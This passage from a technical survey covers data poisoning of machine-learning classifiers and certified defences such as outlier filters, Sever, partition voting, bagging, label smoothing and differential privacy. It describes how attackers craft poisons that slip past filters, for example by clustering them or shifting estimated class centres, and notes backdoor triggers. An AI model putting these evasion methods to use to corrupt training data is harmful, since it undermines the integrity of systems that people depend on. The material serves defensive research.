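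U(θ) = clean loss of θ + ε × highest loss of θ on any example that passes the filter

and every allowed θ gives a valid upper bound on M. Suppose one model has a clean loss of 0.02 and a worst surviving loss of 1.5. With 30% poison, U is 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.47. Another model fits the clean data slightly worse, with a loss of 0.05, but no surviving example costs it more than 0.1. Its U is 0.08, so M is at most 0.08, whichever model the learner ends up with.

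Here the Lipschitz function maps a training example to its loss. For a linear model, the hinge loss changes by at most ‖θ‖ for each unit that x moves, so any example within the sphere has a loss of at most the loss at the centre plus ‖θ‖r_y. The argument doesn't limit how far the poison moves θ. Like the Wasserstein bound, it covers only the average loss and doesn't rule out targeted attacks.

To find a θ with a low U, Steinhardt and colleagues use online learning, in which a model improves over a series of rounds. In each round, the algorithm finds the surviving example with the highest loss under the current θ, computes U(θ), and adjusts θ to reduce it. After εn rounds, the lowest U is the upper bound, and the examples found form a candidate attack. The loss from training on the clean data plus this attack is a lower bound on M.

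The gap between the two numbers is at most the average regret, which is how much worse the sequence of models did per round than the best single model would have. For convex losses, the average regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. With enough poisons, the attack is therefore nearly as harmful as the bound allows, so the bound does not greatly overstate the possible harm.

The certificate depends on two approximations. M limits the loss on the clean training data, which Steinhardt and colleagues assume is close to the test loss. A generalisation bound supports this assumption if ‖θ‖ is limited and n is large. M is also calculated as if the learner trained on all the clean data, although the filter discards some of it. If the discarded examples matter, the true loss can exceed M. Calculating M also requires the clean data, so a designer can use it to assess a filter in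 advance but not to certify a model trained on data that may already contain poison. The exact certificates of Sosnin and colleagues need neither approximation, but so far cover only small problems.

### Which data the filters protect

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filters the true class centres, which no real defender knows. They trained SVMs on MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and on Dogfish, the 1,800 dog and fish pictures that Koh and Liang used. With 30% poison, the upper bounds on the average hinge loss were 0.07 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.10 for Dogfish. Subject to the two approximations, these bounds also limit the error rates to 7% and 10%.

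| Data | Class centres | Poison | Error without poison | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true | up to 30% | 1% | 4% |
| Dogfish | true | up to 30% | 1% | 4% |
| IMDB film reviews | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

The IMDB result used 750 poisoned reviews among 25,000 clean ones. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. These words make the set of permitted examples larger without moving the classes further apart. The upper bound for text was also well above what the attack achieved, partly because the bound ignores the fact that word counts must be whole numbers.

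The good results on digits owe something to the digits. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, attacked linear SVMs with 3% poison and no filter at all. The best attack raised the error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, 7.9 on Dogfish and 31.9 on the Enron spam collection. (The 2012 attack did more damage with a single image, but only 100 clean images stood against it.)

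Suya and colleagues explain the differences with two ratios, both measured along the direction of the clean model's weights. The first divides the gap between the class averages by the spread within each class. The second divides the same gap by the width of the region where the attacker may place poison. The second ratio was 0.23 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.01 for Enron. The sphere and slab filters raised Enron's ratio to 0.11, but the attack still pushed the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without a filter. The evidence from their seven data sets is correlational, though they prove a matching result for one-dimensional data.

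Limiting size alone gives little protection to a learner that updates its model on each new example. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, proved that if the only filter is a limit on the norm of x, an attacker who can insert examples anywhere in the stream can steer logistic regression to almost any chosen θ. The number of poisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. A smaller norm limit slows the attacker down, but it also rejects clean examples and slows learning. The slab filter worked better in their tests when they computed the centres from clean data that the attacker couldn't alter. As with the SVMs, filters worked well when the classes were far apart and there were few features.

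### When the poison moves the filter

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. Suppose an attacker adds two messages with 13 marks each to the toy filter's spam class of 7, 8 and 9. The sphere filter rejects both if it uses the true centre of 8 and a radius of 3. But the average of the five messages is 10, and a sphere of radius 3 around 10 covers 7 to 13, so both poisons pass.

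On MNIST-1-7, the attack in the table moved one class centre, which rotated the line between the centres and the slab with it. The rotated slab included poisons that the original slab would have excluded. With the same attack budget, the error was 40%, compared with at most 4% when the defence used the true centres.

Attackers with smaller budgets could do less damage. With up to 5% poison, the calculated worst-case training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12. This figure is less certain than those for true centres, because the poisoned points now affect one another through the filter and the attacker's problem is no longer convex. Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the worst case partly by random sampling, which can miss it.

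The median of the five spam messages is 9, and a sphere of radius 3 around it would have excluded both poisons. The defender can therefore do better with an estimate of the centre that resists contamination, though such an estimate is harder to find with thousands of features than with one.

### Attacks designed with the filter in mind

In a 2018 paper (journal version 2021), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters against attacks designed to account for filtering. Two were the slab filter and a sphere filter. The other three removed, respectively, examples far from their nearest neighbours, examples that a first model fitted badly, and examples that didn't fit the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter used the poisoned data to estimate what was normal, then removed the most suspicious 5% of each class.

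All the earlier attacks tested failed against these filters. The new attacks, with 3% poison, raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever of the five filters the defender used. On all ten MNIST digits, an attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the filter based on loss and to 15.2% against the sphere filter. MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish were again harder to attack.

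These filters detect examples that are unusual on their own, but an attacker can coordinate the poisons so that no single one looks unusual. Poisons placed next to each other have close neighbours, and poisons that together pull the model towards them have a low loss. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang also proved that grouping poisons needn't weaken an attack. If a filter permits a fixed convex set of inputs for each class, any SVM that an attacker can produce with many different poisons can also be produced with copies of just two.

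The attacker in the main experiments knew the test data and the learner's settings. When the attacker did not know the test data, the strongest attack still raised the error on Enron to 19%. When the defender switched from the hinge loss to the logistic loss, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the filter based on loss greatly reduced the damage.

Part of the problem is the convex loss. A learner that minimised the number of training errors would count each poison as at most one error. With 3% poison, it could therefore make at most 3 percentage points more errors on the clean training data than the best available model. The hinge loss on some poisons is much greater than 1, which is why 3% poison could add 21 percentage points to the test error on Enron. But minimising the number of errors is computationally hard in general, and bounded substitutes aren't convex, so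 an attacker could try to trap the learner in a bad local minimum.

### Looking at the poisons together

A better detector of unusual examples would not be enough. Suppose clean inputs have 10,000 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so nearly every clean input lies about 100 from the centre. If poisons make up 3% of the data and all sit at one point 100 from the centre, each is at a normal distance, but together they move the average by 0.03 × 100 = 3.

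As a group, however, the poisons stand out. Clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction, but the poisons raise the variance in their direction to about 292. If a defender removes examples until no direction has a variance above 2, poison that still makes up 3% of the data can lie at most about 6 from the clean average in any direction, and can shift the overall average by at most about 0.18. For a small share ε of poison, the limit on this shift is proportional to √ε and doesn't depend on the number of features.

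*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to gradients, since a poison influences θ through the gradient of its loss. The method trains a model, computes each example's gradient at the learned θ, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes the examples whose gradients deviate furthest in that direction, retrains, and repeats.

The theorem allows the attacker to replace a share ε of the data with anything. It assumes that the clean examples' gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, at every allowed θ. If the loss is convex and θ must stay within a region of radius r, then with probability at least 90% the expected clean loss is within a constant times σr√ε of the lowest possible. The amount of training data required grows with the number of features.

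By contrast, the parameter bound 2kG/(λn) requires a limit G on the size of every gradient, including those of the poisons. If gradients have 5,000 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, G must be at least about 71, so with 1% poison the bound is about 1.4/λ. For an objective with the same curvature λ, the *Sever* theorem limits how far the parameters move to a constant times σ√ε/λ, which is 0.1/λ before multiplying by the constant. *Sever*'s advantage disappears for very small ε, because √ε shrinks more slowly than ε.

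For the hinge and logistic losses, the 2018 paper guaranteed only that the excess loss is at most on the order of ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 for 1% poison before multiplying by the constant. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* improves this to √ε for convex losses that are Lipschitz in the score, provided the clean inputs have bounded variance in every direction. The Lipschitz condition limits each input's weight in the gradient, so the learner can estimate the gradient with a robust average of the weighted inputs.

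Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their filter on Enron with attacks generated by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's method. With 1% poison, the filter's worst error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4–20.5% for the other defences and 3% without poison. With 3% poison, its worst error rose to 13.5%. In the attacks that caused this increase, the first model classified some poisons correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them until it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less.

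These experiments used a simpler filter than the one in the theorem. It removed a fixed share of examples in each round, and that share was set using the true amount of poison. The experiments also used the most harmful of a set of existing attacks, which is a weaker test than an attack built to get past gradient filtering. The variance assumption can fail too. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary a lot in a few directions, so a filter based on high variance may remove clean examples.

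### Poison that stays close to the clean data

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who accepts less damage to make the poison look more ordinary. The targets were models that predict numbers, such as loan interest rates and house prices. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence.

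Against the least conspicuous attacks, most defences, including *Sever*, left the model with a higher error than no defence, because they discarded useful clean data and left much of the poison. Even against attacks that weren't designed to avoid detection, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of filters, since an attacker who expected no filter would choose a more harmful attack. A filter can limit the damage by forcing the attacker to be inconspicuous, even if it removes no poison.

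Many of the defences also need the amount of poison as an input. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly trains on the examples that the current model fits best. In a small artificial example, it began to miss poisons at about 24% poison, even though the researchers had given it the exact number. At that level, the poisons had pulled the model so far that clean examples could have larger errors than poisoned ones.

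Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and rejects examples that fall too far outside the expected range. The defender doesn't need to know how much of the data is poisoned, and BayesClean beat most of the other defences when poison exceeded 20–30% of the data. The evidence for it is experimental, and it did less well on neural networks than on linear models.

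Poisoned images for neural networks can be even closer to clean ones. A sphere in pixel space would hardly distinguish a photograph altered by gradient matching from the original, so filters for networks usually examine internal features or gradients. According to *SAGE* (2026), none of the five such criteria in an earlier comparison on CIFAR-10 could pick out clean data precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

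Other defences compare the training data with examples verified as clean. They typically need 100 to 1,000 such examples, though one uses 10,000 for CIFAR-10. *SAGE* also uses verified poisons, which investigators of an attack would find anyway.

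## Guarantees from voting and from noise over training sets

Poison that resembles clean data gets past filters, and the known bounds on how far poison can move a deep network's parameters are too large to be useful. A defender can avoid both problems by training many models on different parts or noisy copies of the data and combining their predictions by vote. A few poisoned examples may completely change some of the models, but they can only slightly change each class's share of the votes. The map from the training set to these vote shares therefore has a small Lipschitz constant, however unstable the individual models are.

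### One example, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into m non-overlapping parts and trains one model on each. To classify a test input, it runs all m models and chooses the class with the most votes.

Levine and Feizi compute each example's part from the example itself. For an image, they add up the pixel values, divide by m and use the remainder. Inserting or deleting one example therefore changes only one part. If the defender assigned examples to parts in order, an attacker could insert one at the start and push all the others into different parts. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

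Suppose 250 models vote on a photo, with 160 votes for "dog", 70 for "cat" and 20 for other classes. At worst, one inserted example turns a vote for dog into a vote for cat, which narrows the gap by two. After 44 insertions dog still leads by at least 116 to 114. After 45 there may be a tie at 115. Levine and Feizi resolve ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the certificate is 45 if that class is dog and 44 if it is cat. In general, the prediction can't change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

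(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2

rounded down, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

This is again a margin divided by a sensitivity. The margin in vote shares is 0.64 − 0.28 = 0.36, and one insertion changes each class's share by at most 1/250 = 0.004. Since one share can fall while the other rises, the certificate is 0.36/(2 × 0.004) = 45 insertions. The margin certificate for a trained model has the same form when distance means the largest change to any coordinate, except that the attacker changes the test input instead of the training set.

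The certificate holds for any δ, because the proof already assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model. However, altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two parts, so the 250 models are certified against only 22 altered examples.

The guarantee also applies to test inputs that carry a trigger. It ensures that the vote on such an input is the same whether the training data is poisoned or clean. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, this stops a backdoor only if the trigger can't make models trained on clean data misclassify the input.

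### The price of small parts

Each model trains on only n/m examples. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results, with accuracies in percent. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions against which at least half the test images are correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
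| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

With 3,000 models, each MNIST model learns from about 20 digits and is wrong half the time. The vote is still right 93% of the time because the wrong answers are spread over nine classes. With m models, no certificate can exceed m/2, so adding models raises this limit. But CIFAR-10 photographs are much harder to learn from a few examples, and going from 50 to 250 models divided the votes so much that the certified result fell from 9 to 5.

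Nine changes allow for four altered images among 50,000. The *Checkerboard* backdoor altered 20, and a vote of 50 models can certify at most 12, even when all the models agree. The vote could still withstand the backdoor, because at most 20 of the 50 models would train on a poisoned image. The others would at worst lose a clean image or two, which usually makes little difference, but the certificate has to count every affected model's vote as wrong.

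Against attackers who can only flip labels, Levine and Feizi do much better by splitting up only the labels. They learn image features from all the unlabelled images, then train a small classifier on each part's labels. They assign each image to a part by its position in a sorted list of the images, so a flipped label can't move it to another part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each using about 50 labels, a single model is right 75.8% of the time and the vote is right 89.0% of the time. Half of the test images are certified against 392 flips. The guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can also alter the images.

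*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) increases the certified budgets by using each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed pattern. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both kinds of voting are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the models use the most data-efficient learner.

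### Random noise on the labels

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of a test input, began as a defence against evasion. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) adds the noise to the training set instead. The smoothed learner returns the answer that would be more common if three steps were repeated indefinitely: flipping each training label with probability q, training a model on the result, and classifying the test input.

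If an attacker flips k labels before the noise is added, the distribution of noisy training sets changes slightly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this change, and it is larger when samples from the two distributions are easier to tell apart. Each flipped label adds (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) to the divergence. At q = 0.5 this term is zero, because each noisy label is then equally likely to take either value, whatever the attacker did.

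Let p be the share of runs on the clean data that give the majority answer. To change that answer, the attacker has to bring the share down to one half. The divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability p is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). Training a model and classifying an input can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the attacker needs at least this much divergence in the labels. The prediction is therefore certified as long as

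k(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) ≤ −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

If p = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 1.61. With q = 0.3, each flip adds 0.34 to the left-hand side, so the certificate covers four flips. With q = 0.45, each flip adds only 0.020, so it covers 80. But nearly half the labels in each run are then wrong, and few learners would still give the same answer 99% of the time.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these models by using linear least squares. The score of a test input is then a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Randomly flipping the labels makes the score a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound for such sums, bounds the probability that the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The certificate has no sampling error, and the extra computation grows only linearly with n.

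On Dogfish, the method had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could have reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. On MNIST-1-7, its accuracy without poison was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended classifier. It performed worse with more classes. Levine and Feizi report that the method's accuracy was below 60% on all ten digits and that its median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 175 flips, less than half the median for their own method.

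### Random subsets of the data

Bagging, an old technique for improving accuracy, trains each model on a "bag" of b examples drawn at random with replacement from the training set, then takes a vote among the models. Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging also protects against poisoning, whatever the learner.

If k of the n examples are poisoned, a bag contains none of them with probability (1 − k/n)ᵇ. Clean bags produce the same models as before, so even if every other model obeys the attacker, no class's vote share can move by more than

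1 − (1 − k/n)ᵇ

If the attacker replaces training examples, the prediction is safe when the gap between the top two labels' vote shares is more than twice the fraction of bags that contain poison. On MNIST, with 60,000 training images, bags of 100 images and 100 poisons, about 15% of the bags contain poison, so a gap of more than 0.31 is enough. Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of the test images against 100 poisons with bags of this size and 1,000 models.

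The bags have to be small. Since no gap exceeds 1, a certificate requires more than half of the bags to be clean, so a bag can contain at most about 0.69 poisons on average. With bags of 500 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, the certificate covers at most about 69 poisons, even if the vote is unanimous. Larger bags make the models more accurate but lower this limit.

The number of changes that can be certified also depends on their type. With 60,000 images, bags of 30 and a gap of 0.8, the formulas certify robustness to about 1,010 replaced, 1,190 inserted or 3,130 deleted examples. Deletion is the weakest attack because it only shrinks the clean training set.

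Jia and colleagues proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the learner, provided the vote shares are known exactly. Computing them exactly would require a model for every possible bag, so in practice the defender estimates them from a sample of bags, which partition voting does not require. If the defender trains 1,000 models to sort 10,000 test images into ten classes, and allows at most a 0.1% chance that any of the certificates is wrong, a unanimous vote shows only that the true share is at least 98.2%.

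### Limiting both the number and the size of changes

Bagging counts a bag as compromised even if only one image in it is barely altered. An earlier method called RAB adds Gaussian noise to every training image, which hides small changes, but it takes no subsets, so every model trains on all the poisoned images. Rose and Oprea combine the two ideas by drawing a bag and then adding noise to each image in it.

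Suppose a bag contains c poisoned images, each moved by a straight-line distance of at most δ. Together they move the bag by at most δ√c. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel, the probability of any outcome, such as a vote for "cat", can change by at most

h(c) = 2Φ(δ√c / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This quantity is the total variation distance between the noisy clean bag and the noisy poisoned bag. Averaging over bags, each class's vote share can change by at most

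Σ P(c) h(c)

where P(c) is the probability of drawing c poisoned images. Like the bagging bound, this certifies the prediction if the gap is more than twice the result.

With n = 60,000, b = 100, k = 100 and σ = 0.5, about 84.6% of the bags contain no poison, 14.1% contain one poisoned example and 1.2% contain two. If δ = 1, then h(1) is 0.68, h(2) is 0.84 and the sum is about 0.107, compared with the change of 0.154 that plain bagging allows. The noise therefore reduces the gap needed from 0.31 to 0.21. If δ = 2, h(1) is 0.95 and the sum is 0.147, nearly the same as for plain bagging.

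Rose and Oprea found the same limit in experiments on MNIST with these values of b and σ, using a family of related distances that gives tighter certificates than total variation alone. The certificates were substantially larger for δ = 1 than for unlimited changes, but the advantage had almost disappeared by δ = 2. More noise would hide larger changes, but it makes the models less accurate and the votes more divided. Without poison, plain bagging always did better than bagging with noise.

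Many clean-label attacks on photographs lie beyond that limit. A change of 8/255 to every colour value moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.7. With σ = 0.35, the noise level Rose and Oprea used to compare values of δ on CIFAR-10, h(1) is 0.99. A change that a human checker would overlook therefore weakens the certificate almost as much as replacing the entire image.

To defend against a backdoor, the defender also adds noise to the test input and replaces δ√c with √(δ²c + δ_t²), where δ_t limits the size of the trigger. On MNIST-1-7, with δ and δ_t both equal to 1, RAB certified essentially nothing once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. Rose and Oprea's method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% at 2%, which is about 260 images. Those images move the whole training set by up to √260, or about 16, whereas a bag of 100 contains about two of them and moves by about 1.4.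 The classifier is not yet useful at 2%, however, because one that ignores its training data and always answers "1" would be certified on about half of the test images, against any amount of poison.

Noise on the labels helped only in two-class problems. On MNIST-1-7, strong noise on both images and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set, further than plain bagging did. With ten classes, label noise did more harm than good. A learner can recover much of a noisy image from its other pixels, but each image has only one label.

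The same analysis covers partition voting if the vote is treated as picking one of the m models at random. Rose and Oprea rederive a result by Saxena and colleagues (2026) for the case where noise is added only to the test input. If the attacker changes r of the m parts and the noise limits the trigger's effect on any model's vote to τ, the vote shares move by at most r/m + (1 − r/m)τ. With 250 models, ten changed parts and τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.136. Unlike the certificate for plain partition voting, this one doesn't assume that the trigger fails on clean models.

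### Differential privacy

A defender can also randomise the learner itself. Differential privacy is a standard for learning from personal records without revealing whether any one person's record was included. A learner is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets A and B that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

P(learner returns a model in S from A) ≤ e^ε × P(learner returns a model in S from B)

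Let S be the models that block one particular legitimate email. If the attacker replaces k training examples one at a time, each replacement multiplies the probability of ending up in S by at most e^ε. After k replacements, it has grown by a factor of at most

exp(kε)

In Lipschitz terms, the logarithm of the probability of any outcome changes by at most ε per example.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) extends this argument from probabilities to expected losses. The expected value of a non-negative loss is the integral, over all non-negative thresholds, of the probability that the loss exceeds the threshold. Each of these probabilities grows by a factor of at most exp(kε), so the expected loss does too. To multiply the expected loss by τ, an attacker therefore needs at least ln(τ)/ε poisoned examples.

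Suppose a private two-class learner with ε = 0.1 mislabels an email in 10% of its runs on clean data. To raise this to 50%, a factor of five, an attacker needs at least ln(5)/0.1 ≈ 16.1 poisons, which means 17. With ε = 10, the bound gives no guarantee, because it allows a single poison to multiply the probability by about 22,000. People who work on privacy commonly accept values of ε up to 10 as a rule of thumb.

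The bound is over the learner's random choices, which the attacker can't see in advance. It doesn't certify the single model that a company trains and deploys, because that model may come from an unlucky run. To certify an individual prediction, a defender would have to train many private models and take a vote, as in bagging.

Many private learners satisfy only a weaker definition, which adds a small number η to the right-hand side of the inequality. Over k replacements, this term grows to η(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With enough replacements, an attacker may therefore be able to make a possible outcome impossible, which can never happen under the strict definition.

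Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners. The attacks succeeded once they altered enough examples, but did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Private learners may be more robust than the bound guarantees, or better attacks may exist.

### Making a learner private

One way to make a convex learner private is to train it as usual and then add noise to θ. The noise has to be large enough to hide the training sensitivity, which is the furthest that replacing one example can move θ. With n = 10,000, λ = 0.01 and gradients of length at most 1, the sensitivity is at most Δ = 0.02. If the noise vector v has a probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖v‖/Δ), moving θ by at most Δ changes the density of the noisy θ at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

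For p parameters, the average length of this noise is pΔ/ε. With 100 parameters and ε = 0.1 it is 20, five times as long as a θ of length 4. With a million examples and the same λ, it would be 0.2. A guarantee with a small ε is therefore practical when the data set is large compared with the number of parameters.

Deep networks have no useful bound on the training sensitivity, so private training adds noise at every step instead. The usual method, DP-SGD, computes the gradient for each example in a batch separately and clips any longer than a chosen limit C. One example can then change the average over a batch of B examples by at most C/B, and the learner adds Gaussian noise in proportion to this bound. Handling the gradients separately takes extra time and memory, and the user has to find a good value of C. Clipping also biases the average because it shrinks the longest gradients, which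 tend to come from misclassified examples, the ones the model could learn the most from.

*DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) avoids clipping by using 1-Lipschitz layers. The gradient for a layer's weights depends on the size of the layer's input and on how much the later layers amplify changes. If no layer can increase distances, neither factor can grow with depth. Without bias terms, the norm of the gradient for each weight matrix is at most the norm of the network's input times the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the scores. If each layer could double distances, the limit for one matrix in a 16-layer network would be 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as large.

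A small input sensitivity therefore helps limit training sensitivity here, but it isn't sufficient. The method also needs a cap on the length of the inputs, a loss that is Lipschitz in the scores, noise at every step and a limited number of steps. Béthune and colleagues designed the method for privacy, but Ma and colleagues' bounds apply to any differentially private learner.

On seven of nine tabular data sets, the method came within about one point of DP-SGD on AUROC, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. It was 7.8 points worse on one of the others and 8.3 points better on the last. Keeping the layers 1-Lipschitz takes the same amount of computation at any batch size, so the method can use large batches, which require less noise. The trained network also comes with margin certificates, but the method requires an unusual network design.

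### Comparing the costs

Jia and colleagues compared bagging with two of the alternatives on MNIST-1-7, against an attacker who could change 50 training examples in any way. Bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, while differential privacy and a method that randomly flips pixels and labels both had 0%. The private learner had ε = 0.3, so the factor in its guarantee for 50 poisons was e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. The random-flipping method's guarantee depends on the number of changed values, and replacing 50 images can change all 784 pixels and the label of each, or 39,250 values. The comparison favors bagging, whose guarantee depends on the number of changed examples. Against an attacker who only flips labels, the random-flipping method would have to cover just 50 changed values.

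Partition voting needs the least computation of the voting methods, because each example goes into only one model. Training 50 CIFAR-10 models took Levine and Feizi about 75 minutes on a single graphics processor. Their 3,000 MNIST models took about 13 and a half hours, but a defender can train them in parallel. Bagging needs more computation because the bags overlap. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models on bags of 100 images for MNIST, and 1,000 models on bags of 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. Both collections contain a million images in total, 17 to 20 times the size of the original training set. Training 1,000 models on noisy copies of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, as RAB's approach requires for deep networks, would process 50 times as many images in each pass as training on Rose and Oprea's bags.

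All these methods must also run every model on each test input. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this, but only for linear models and attacks that flip labels.

Better features reduce the loss of accuracy from small training sets. Jia and colleagues greatly increased bagging's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training each model on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. A model can then learn the classes from 100 examples. The certificate covers poison in the CIFAR-10 images but assumes that nobody poisoned the pretrained network, which every model in the vote shares.

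## How much poison is enough: fractions, counts and limits for any learner

Some of the guarantees so far, such as those for the sphere and slab filters, express the limit on poisoning as a share of the training set. Others, such as the voting certificates, express it as a number of examples. The two are interchangeable for a fixed training set, but not when the data grow. If an attacker needs to poison 1% of the data, that means 500 images for a model trained on 50,000 images and ten million pages for one trained on a billion web pages. If 500 examples are enough at any size, collecting more data gives no protection and gives the attacker more places to insert them.

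### Two rules that fit the same data

The oldest limit concerns the share. In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, each training example has a fixed probability of coming from an attacker, who can choose its content and its label. The other examples are clean. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1988 (journal version 1993) that no learner can reliably reach an error of e unless the malicious share is below

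e/(1 + e)

For e = 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents the proof as an example of a general technique in which the attacker makes two rules produce the same training data. Suppose two rules for sorting mail agree on everything except newsletters, which one labels spam and the other labels ham. Newsletters make up 10% of mail, so 1,000 clean messages include 100 correctly labeled newsletters. The attacker adds 100 newsletters with the opposite label, which make up 9.1% of the resulting 1,100 messages. The learner now has 100 newsletters with each label, and it would have the same data if the other rule were true. Whichever label it assigns to newsletters, it is wrong about all of them under one of the two rules, which is an error of 10%.

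Collecting more mail doesn't help, because both piles of newsletters grow together. Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes a lot of data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to e/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the malicious share and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples this lower bound.

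The limit doesn't depend on newsletters making up exactly 10% of mail, as they do in the example. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (2013) notes that a slight variant of the argument works for linear classifiers whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Two planes through the centre at an angle of 18° disagree on 10% of the sphere, and the attacker fills that region with wrong labels.

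The limit assumes that the filter always gives the same answer to the same message. A filter that tosses a coin for each newsletter gets half of them wrong under either rule, for an error of 5%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) states that with a malicious share s, the best error for a learner that gives fixed answers is about s/(1 − s), and that no learner can do better than half of that. Its algorithm comes as close to this half as desired with a reasonable amount of data. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the limit on the malicious share as 2e/(1 + 2e), which matches the coin-tossing calculation and is 16.7% for e = 10%.

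With 1% poison, s/(1 − s) is 1.01%. Given enough data, a learner that minimises the number of training errors can achieve this error rate, although such a learner is usually impractical. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate email with the same share of poison, so most of that damage came from the way the filter learned.

Random label errors are much easier to tolerate. If each label flips with probability 30%, a rule whose true error is r disagrees with a fraction 0.3 + 0.4r of the labels. The true rule disagrees with 30% of them and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 34%, so with enough data the learner still picks the true rule. This works for any flip rate below 50%. An attacker does more harm with 9.1% by putting all the wrong labels on newsletters.

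For a rare kind of message, the limit is effectively a number of poisoned emails rather than a fraction of the training set. If newsletters made up 0.01% of a million emails, the attacker would need only about 100 poisoned emails to match the number of clean newsletters. The filter's average error would hardly change, but its decisions about newsletters would no longer be reliable.

### Attackers who see the whole training set

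Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that for some goals, the share of training examples an attacker needs to replace shrinks as the training set grows. Their attacker sees all n training examples before replacing any, and every replacement has a correct label. If a deterministic learner trained on clean random data gets a particular test input wrong with probability at least one over some fixed power of n, the attacker can raise that probability to nearly 1 by replacing about √n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The same holds for other failures, such as returning a model whose error is above a chosen level.

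The proof uses concentration of measure, a property of random data that coin tosses can illustrate. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000. The bad outcomes in this example are those with at least 5,117 heads, which occur about 1% of the time. About 99% of outcomes have at least 4,884 heads, so changing at most 233 tails to heads makes them bad. With a million coins, the same calculation gives about 2,330 changes, which is ten times as many but only 0.23% of the coins, down from 2.3%. In the theorem, the training examples take the place of the coins, and the bad outcomes are the training sets on which the learner fails.

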